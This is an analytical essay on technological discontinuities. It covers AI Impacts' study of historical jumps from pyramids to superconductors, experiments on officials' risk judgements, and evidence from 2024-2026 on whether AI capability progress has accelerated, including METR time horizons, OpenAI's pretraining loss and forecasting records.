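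Their example of success is Nokia, then a leading maker of mobile phones. The company required staff to report any unusual event in the supply chain to one senior executive. In March 2000 a small fire broke out at a Philips factory that made chips for Nokia. It looked unimportant, but Nokia's troubleshooter investigated and realised that it could disrupt more than 5% of the company's annual production. Nokia quickly formed a team to respond. Ericsson, which bought chips from the same factory, reacted more slowly and lost sales worth about $400 million.

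Comparing two companies that faced the same fire is better than most comparisons in this literature, but the companies differed in many other ways. Researchers also usually find such cases by starting from a disaster and looking back for the ignored sign. Employees ignore many other odd events that turn out to mean nothing, and those don't become case studies. To judge a chief worry officer fairly, a company would have to count the false alarms he or she pursued as well as the problems caught in time.

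### Whether officials behave like the public

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, because officials are busy, few in number and wary of revealing how they make decisions. Blair and colleagues expect their results to hold for officials too. They cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found in 2022 that experiments usually give similar results on the public and on political elites.

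In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) surveyed British members of parliament and British and American government employees working on policy. Participants imagined that they were their country's national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran attacks that country's military bases in the Middle East with chemical weapons, killing at least 4,700 of its troops and 6,100 local civilians, and the government must choose between a nuclear and a conventional response. The researchers showed some participants an opinion poll in which 81% of citizens would support a nuclear response, and showed others a poll in which support was low.

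All three groups were more willing to support a nuclear strike on Iran when the poll showed high support. But when North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, the poll had a clear effect only on the British government employees. In a third scenario, India threatened Pakistan with a nuclear strike, and all the groups found the threat more credible if the Indian public supported it.

Smetana and colleagues also report that earlier studies found large gaps between elites and the public in attitudes to nuclear strikes, with elites strongly reluctant even where a nuclear weapon had a military advantage. This is compatible with Kertzer's finding, because two groups can disagree about a strike and still respond to news about it in the same way. For example, if 60% of the public and 30% of officials approve of a strike, a piece of news might raise both figures by 10 points. Similarly, officials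 may well start with different beliefs about a new disease because they know the existing plans, but still react to a comparison with SARS much as other people do.

Smetana and colleagues varied public opinion rather than historical comparisons, so their results bear on such comparisons only indirectly. A comparison that persuades the public can affect policy if officials pay attention to public opinion, even if no official believes the comparison.

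None of the experiments described here presented the same hazard to officials as a break with the past in one version and as a continuation in another. Such an experiment would have to keep the facts identical, since officials ought to respond to different facts. Often a hazard can truthfully be described either way. In January 2020, a briefing could have called the virus in Wuhan "a close relative of the SARS virus" or "a virus never seen in people before". Researchers could randomly assign emergency planners to read one description, the other, or neither.

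The planners would then estimate how likely a large outbreak was and divide a fixed budget between a plan for one scenario, general preparedness and waiting for more information. They would also write down what evidence would change their minds. A second briefing could provide that evidence, to test whether one description made planners slower to adjust.

To measure the harm done by wrongly describing a risk as a break with the past or as more of the same, researchers would need hazards whose outcomes are known. They could give planners the records available at the time of outbreaks such as Fort Dix, SARS and Covid-19, with names and dates disguised, and score each planner's choices by the losses that would have followed. The set would have to include dangers that faded as well as ones that spread, because otherwise whichever description made planners more cautious would always appear better.

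The main obstacle is recruiting enough officials. If choices were otherwise evenly split and the description shifted them by only 7.4 percentage points, the effect Blair and colleagues found, researchers would need about 700 planners in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. They would need only about 90 per group to detect a 20-point effect. Giving each planner several hazards, with the description chosen at random for each, would reduce the number needed, but experienced planners might recognise the cases despite the disguise.

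## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

Planners need to know how often to expect something new, and for technology there is at least a rough count. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on several years of work at AI Impacts, a research project that hoped to learn whether AI might advance in sudden leaps. Katja Grace and her colleagues looked for such leaps in the history of other technologies, from pyramids to superconductors.

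### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trend. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from questions on Facebook and Quora, conversations, image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and a public offer of payment, which Discover magazine reported as $50 to $500 for a strong example. For each suggestion, the researchers needed a measure with a historical record, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They did not finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions, and for many they found no usable data.

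Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and a new invention suddenly adds 60, or 30 years of progress at the old rate. If the previous record was five years old, the trend would have added 10 units by then, so the researchers subtract those five years and count a jump of 25 years. By this definition, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress at once has not jumped.

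Many technologies grow by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. If a measure stood at 100 and had been growing by 2% a year, an invention that raised it to 160 would have jumped about 24 years ahead of the trend, compared with 30 years if the measure had been growing by 2 points a year. The researchers usually chose between a straight line and an exponential, depending on which fitted the earlier record, and did not look for better curves.

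This method can give absurd results when data are thin. Columbus's second voyage to America was faster than his first, which works out as a jump of 1,465 years. AI Impacts suggests the second was faster because of chance, experience and knowing the destination. To exclude such cases, a researcher called a jump "robust" only if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, and Columbus's voyage did not qualify.

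### Ten jumps of more than a century

Grace and her colleagues examined 37 trends. They found ten events that caused robust jumps of more than 100 years and five that caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier trends were too unclear for the researchers to be confident. The ten largest robust cases, with sizes mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), were:

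| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The ship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 |
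| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for conducting without resistance | 140 |

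The atomic bomb made the largest jump, measured in years of earlier progress, partly because explosives had improved so slowly. Engineers compare explosives by relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT that does the same work as one unit of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, this had doubled twice, from roughly 0.5 to 2. The Nagasaki bomb reached about 4,500, adding eleven doublings at once. At one doubling every 500 years, that is about 5,500 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates about 7,000 years from data on individual explosives, and more than 3,000 with other ways of drawing the trend.

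AI Impacts attributes the jump to nuclear weapons to the huge gap in energy between nuclear and chemical reactions. There was also no long period of weaker atomic bombs. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* explains that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised it was feasible, and by then the bomb was already worth its enormous cost.

The atomic bomb did not clearly jump ahead of the trend in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers a whole bomb and the second only the explosive. Still, it helps explain how well-informed people in the 1940s could disagree about whether the bomb was a new kind of weapon.

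### Jumps that someone could have seen coming

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Until then ships had held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The plane averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

Planes had become fast gradually, however. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes kept getting faster every few years, but this did not affect the Atlantic record because no plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles nonstop. Once planes had the range, the record jumped to reflect sixteen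 years of progress in speed.

An example with invented figures illustrates the mechanism. Suppose ocean liners travel at 25 knots and gain a quarter of a knot a year. Planes also start at 25 knots but gain 5 knots a year, and they cannot cross the ocean for the first 16 years. By then liners travel at 29 knots and planes at 105. The speed record for the crossing jumps by 76 knots, or 304 years of progress at the liners' rate, even though planes improved by a steady 5 knots a year.

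The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case, because physics ties its speed to its range. Its engines burn for only a small part of the flight, and then it coasts like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest distance it can travel is v²/g, where v is its speed when the engines stop and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Grace estimates that a missile needs a ground speed of about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The previous record, set by a plane in 1945, was 288 knots.

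Intercontinental missiles could not beat the planes' record by a small margin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the jump would have been less than a century of progress at the earlier rate only if the first missile had travelled at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres of its launch site. The Soviet R-7, which first flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957, probably travelled at about 10,000 knots. It cut the shortest delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

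Grace points out that anyone watching both trends could have forecast this jump. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, and the Atlantic record was bound to leap once rockets were fast enough to reach another continent. This is easier to see in hindsight, since many technologies improve quickly and never cross such a threshold. But planners can at least look for technologies that are improving fast but don't yet affect the measure being tracked, perhaps because they lack range or cost too much.

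Planners could not have foreseen the jump in superconductors by watching a ceramic steadily improve, because no ceramic was doing so before 1986. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, and physicists understood a theory from 1957 to rule this out above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and the next year another that worked above 90 kelvin.

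### A ship 400 years early, or eleven

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. At her launch in 1858 she had about six times the volume of any other ship. *Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) compares her with the Royal Navy's largest warships because AI Impacts had no complete record of ship sizes. This seems reasonable, since three years before her launch the largest ship of any kind was only about 4% larger than the largest warship. If warships were growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the trend by cargo capacity and 407 years ahead by weight.

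The growth of warships had been speeding up, and their record closely fits a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. For cargo capacity that date is about 1869. On that curve, ships would have reached unlimited size by then, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most about 11 years early. Measured this way, the Great Eastern was 11 years ahead of the trend by cargo capacity and 13 by weight.

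The smaller figures are not necessarily better. The hyperbola described the past well but forecast the future badly, since nobody built a longer ship until 1899. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere independently investigated the ship and measured her lead by the time until a longer one was built, which put her 41 years ahead. He also found that she was not quite twice as long as earlier ships. Doubling every dimension of a ship gives it eight times the volume. A planner who hears that something is "400 years ahead of trend" should therefore ask how the trend was drawn.

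### Jumps that mattered little, and progress without a jump

The Great Eastern was also a commercial failure. Its first voyage to America earned $120,000 instead of the expected $700,000, and it never filled its cargo holds. After its owners sold it in 1864, it laid telegraph cables, including the second Atlantic cable in the table.

The Paris Gun likewise did little for Germany. In 1918 it fired shells 42 kilometres high to hit Paris from about 75 miles away. The shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was accurate enough only to hit a city. It killed about 250 people and did not change the course of the war. It had a longer influence on weapons research, though. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018), the German army turned to rockets partly because the Versailles Treaty had banned the gun, and this work led to the V-2.

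Penicillin was a major medical advance, but AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) reports that neither syphilis cases nor syphilis deaths in the United States jumped even ten years ahead of their trend. Deaths fell fastest around 1940, before American factories were making the drug. An older treatment with arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it, so penicillin was not clearly better at curing those who finished. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it. Penicillin treatment took about eight days, and nearly everyone could complete it.

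With data on the share of all syphilis patients who were cured, AI Impacts might have found a jump. In *Penicillin and syphilis*, it guesses that penicillin could have been worth at least thirty years of progress on that measure. It also looked only at syphilis, and penicillin treats many other infections.

Jumps were most common in features that are useful but not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. One possible reason is that companies compete steadily on what customers pay for, which leaves fewer large improvements to make at once. Atlantic liners fit this idea, because their owners competed for the speed record and their speed increased gradually.

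A technology can also change a great deal without a jump. The land speed record rose by about 1.8 miles an hour per year shortly before the first jet-propelled cars, and by 164 miles an hour per year afterwards. Yet no single car was ten years ahead of the trend over the record's whole history. In the terms used earlier, this is a trend break without a discontinuity. Similarly, cases in an epidemic can grow along a smooth curve and still overwhelm hospitals within weeks.

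The size of a jump matters less to planners than whether their plans depend on the measure that jumped. The intercontinental missile mattered because it cut warning time by hours, whereas few plans depended on how high a shell could fly.

### What follows a jump

Grace noticed that growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, planners who see a jump should prepare for further rapid progress instead of treating the jump as a single event.

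Jumps ahead of the trend are exceptions, but they can be large. The Egyptians went from the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser to the 146.5-metre Great Pyramid in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. After the Great Eastern, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Both projects involved exceptional spending on a single object, which may be why nobody surpassed them for so long, but two cases are too few to establish this.

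### The odds for a single technology

Of the 38 trends in AI Impacts' final count, 12 (about 32%) had at least one robust jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. This overstates the rate for technology in general, because people had suggested many of the cases because they looked abrupt. AI Impacts calls the result a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

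The count also depends on the choice of measures. Four of the ten events come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. Two of those four are telegraph cables, and the first failed after about a month. It had taken 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The first cable might not have counted as a jump at all if the measure had been the speed of long reports instead of short messages. Similarly, AI Impacts (2022) later found one jump of more than ten years in the greatest height reached by a person, compared with six for objects.

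In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged whether each had jumped, relying mainly on its Wikipedia article. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He considered 12 of the possible jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. These 12 include Gutenberg's printing press, radar and cheap aluminium.

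Sempere then assumed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 of 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up. This assumption has some support, because AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies, nearly all of which he had marked as big jumps, and had found jumps in three.

Sempere's judgements are subjective, and someone interested in jumps may see too many. His list also mixes narrow subjects, such as condoms, with broad ones, such as rockets, where a jump somewhere is more likely. It includes perpetual motion machines, which cannot work. He compared broad and narrow subjects and found the same share of big jumps in both, but 50 technologies are too few to learn much from the comparison.

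He also estimated how often jumps happen. Leaving out printing, the big ones arrived on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. That is about 1% a year for technologies that jump at all, and about 0.1% a year for technologies overall. AI Impacts also found an average of about 0.1% a year for each trend. But when its researchers pooled all the years covered, the rate of jumps of any size was about 0.02% a year, because the records include thousands of years with very little data.

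If a technology has a 0.1% chance of a large jump each year, a precaution against that jump is worthwhile only if it would avert a loss at least a thousand times its yearly cost. An agency that follows 200 technologies, however, should expect a large jump about once every five years, which is a much better argument for general preparedness. The 0.1% figure is also only a starting point, since someone in 1956 who knew how quickly rockets were gaining speed had good reason to put the chance of a jump in the next few years far higher.

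## Whether AI progress has broken its trend

AI Impacts could compare a new ship with centuries of older ones, but the record for modern AI covers only a few years. In 2019 a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, could just about write coherent paragraphs. By the autumn of 2026 such models were settling famous open problems in mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether this rapid progress has recently sped up, and a planner who extrapolates from the wrong part of the record can be off by a factor of three within a year.

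### How to test for a trend break

One way to test for a break in the trend of AI progress is to fit each candidate curve to only the earlier results and see which best predicts the later ones. Recent results that lie above a line drawn through old ones are weak evidence of a break, because some would do so by chance. A better fit to past results from a bent line than from a straight one is also weak evidence, because the bent line has more adjustable parameters and always fits at least as well.

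Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to four measures of what AI models can do. The first, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines scores on dozens of benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into one number. The second, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete. The third combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth comes from WeirdML, a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools.

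They fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, which means constant progress. The fastest was a hyperbola, which fit the growth of warships before 1858 very well but forecast later growth badly. The others included a line that could bend once, several smooth upward curves, and separate lines for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and for all other models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024.

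For the time horizon, the researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measured how far it missed the results of the following six months. They then added the next result and repeated the process until the data ran out. They scored each curve by squaring its misses, averaging them and taking the square root, which penalises one big miss more than several small ones with the same total. Misses of 2, 2 and 2 points score 2, but misses of 0, 0 and 6 score about 3.5.

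Progress since 2023 had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, using one line for reasoning models and another for other models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of a break on that measure.

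The researchers could not say exactly how fast progress had become, because several other accelerating curves fit each measure nearly as well. This is a serious gap for planners, since forecasts from a steeper straight line and from a curve that keeps bending upwards soon differ widely. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes made within a few months. Developers were letting models compute for longer before answering and relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check.

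Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up are mostly tests of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can apply reinforcement learning to these skills much more easily than to skills that need a human judge. The WeirdML result is weak evidence in the other direction because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The pair of lines also relied on hindsight. In early 2024 nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models, because no company had released one. The test is therefore good evidence that the trend broke, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the break.

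Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the scale used to measure ability. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, the chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model at the question's own level succeeds 50% of the time, a model one unit better 73% and a model two units better 88%. A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that equal steps on such a scale are not equal amounts of ability. It suggests that the trends in the ECI and the time horizon may both have changed slope in 2024 because of a shared quirk of measurement, which is possible because both measures draw heavily on similar tasks.

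### Sixteen hours or fifty-four

The time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is hours of human work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, and a model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its fitted success rate is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

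METR's estimates, most of which Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists, rose as follows:

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
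| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives the figure for Opus 4.5. From GPT-4 to o1, the time horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it grew eighteenfold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. METR's original paper estimated a doubling time of seven months. At that pace, o1's 40-minute horizon would have grown to 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026, which is below METR's range for Opus 4.6.

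Suppose a planner in late 2025 started from 5 hours. With seven-month doublings, she would expect about 16 hours a year later (5 × 2^(12/7)), or two working days. With doublings every 3.5 months, she would expect about 54 hours (5 × 2^(12/3.5)), or nearly seven working days. After two years, the slower trend would give 54 hours and the faster one about 580 hours, or more than three months of full-time work.

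The latest values don't show which trend line to use. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, when the slower trend would have reached about 7 hours and the faster one about 9. Both fall inside METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee explains that METR needs tasks hard enough for a model to fail, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set, so the upper limit of its range was mostly guesswork.

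Anthropic announced its next large model, Mythos, about two months later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used its scores on other tests to estimate its time horizon at around 40 hours, which is longer than the 30 hours people took on the longest task in METR's set. He also noted that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of only about one hour at an 80% success rate, a more relevant figure for anyone who has to rely on the result.

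In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks that required judgement.

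### The fall in prediction error

The most dramatic evidence of a break comes from numbers that companies used to keep private. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then make it useful with reinforcement learning and other methods. They measure progress in pretraining by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next word or piece of a word in text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives losses on the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability these models gave to the correct next piece was 37%, 40% and 47%.

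*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. On the fitted lines, nine months at the new rate put OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. That is less than the ten years AI Impacts required for a jump, and the gain came from several models rather than one.

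Some of the apparent break may be an artefact. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because the company improved its models mainly after pretraining. The earlier trend is therefore a poor guide to what steady effort on pretraining would have achieved. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens during this period, which can alter the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement produced the graph's shape, though thezvi doubts it.

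LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a plainer explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, using computing power that was already available. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. OpenAI mostly agrees. It attributes the acceleration largely to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, though it says AI contributed usefully to the design of its most recent models.

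Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend, while their scores on the ECI and MCI, a METR index, did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that the loss does not capture this. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise stresses that the loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

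### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own index of test scores, which includes three unreleased models and turns sharply upwards around October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders largely have to trust it.

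The doubling is better supported than the explanation for it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a sudden improvement with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fits METR's graph well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* split the ECI by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to AIs doing research, because AI agents were too weak at the time. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

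According to Rodriguez, METR argues that a research breakthrough, new data or a hiring spree might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted so long, and that more computing power was not the cause either. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether this answers nostalgebraist's objection.

Growth in total revenue can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company earns 30 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their total goes from 31 to 100, 370 and 1,810, so it grows 3.2-fold in the first year, 3.7-fold in the second and 4.9-fold in the third.

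The explanation matters most for forecasts. If Anthropic made a one-time gain, its progress should continue along a steeper straight line. If AI is speeding up AI research, each gain could bring the next one sooner, which is recursive self-improvement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if the first doubling of speed takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the speed becomes infinite after two years. This growth is hyperbolic, and the forecast depends on whether the halving continues.

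### Famous problems and ordinary research

Mathematics provides the clearest break. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to December 2026. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, averaging less than one a year and never more than four. The list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so djbinder did not pick problems that suited AI.

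In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. It had tried about 4,000 problems. The Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, followed in November.

Such a sudden change can come from gradual improvement. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and a model has to get every step right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes about 0.5% of proofs. At 95% it completes 8%, and at 99% about 60%. A model that improved steadily would appear to gain the ability to write such proofs suddenly, much as the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped once planes had the range to cross.

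Models have made less striking progress on AI research itself. For its November update, METR gave them research tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected their results.

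METR used a contest in which entrants train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the best AI was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300.

These results are compatible with a large speed-up, because a tool can help a researcher without being able to replace her. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. However, the task had a clear measure of success, unlike choosing what to research.

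### Measures that have not broken

National productivity statistics are a poor way to detect a break in AI's trend, because its effects would show up in them late and faintly. If AI doubled the speed of tasks that take up 2% of all working hours, it would save 1% of hours and raise output per hour by about 1%, which statisticians could easily mistake for an ordinary good year.

Tests on real work are more informative. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. METR had found a similar gap in programming. In March 2026, its researchers estimated that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests (summarised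 in METR's *Notes*).

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. On OpenAI's real tasks, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam's conclusion that the charts are badly misleading seems right about messy work. But a benchmark that poorly reflects AI's present value can still be a good guide to what AI can do on tasks where success is easy to check, including some dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer systems.

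### How the forecasters did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests ("superforecasters") and 80 subject experts estimated future risks and progress. When the institute scored the near-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. In July 2025 AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

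Forecasters seem not to have corrected for this completely. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, they still expected a proof in about 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows these trends closely, expected AI to speed up research only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times for Anthropic. Todd had reasoned in the spring that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up overall progress only 1.2 times, because they also need computing power for experiments.

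People who expected acceleration also made mistakes. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI progress speeding itself up until AI far surpassed people. In August 2025, commenters in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, compared the scenario's steepest curve with METR's results. The curve reached a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of the year, but GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. One commenter also noted that models were at 75% on a coding benchmark, while the scenario had them at 85% by the end of the month. Yet thezvi judged in November 2026 that the speed-up in AI research was several months ahead of the scenario.

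Forecasters who extended the old, slower trend mostly underestimated benchmark results, while those who used benchmark trends to predict changes in ordinary work mostly predicted too much change. A planner can make either mistake by choosing a measure that doesn't fit her question. The record is also short, and the same few surprises affected most of these forecasts, so it cannot show which kind of forecaster will do better next.

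### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out how they plan to keep very capable AI safe. They rely on an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. This lets them test their safety methods on each generation of models and plan only for abilities that might appear over the next few generations. They write that if a single step led from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very probably have failed to foresee some major problem.

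The assumption does not limit how fast AI can improve per year. Suppose a capability index rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in inputs. If inputs grow tenfold every year, the index gains 10 points a year, and if they start growing tenfold every six months, it gains 20. The yearly trend has then broken, but the assumption still holds because each tenfold increase still brings 10 points. It would fail if the next tenfold increase brought 50. Shah and colleagues think accelerating progress is plausible because AI systems may come to do much of the research.

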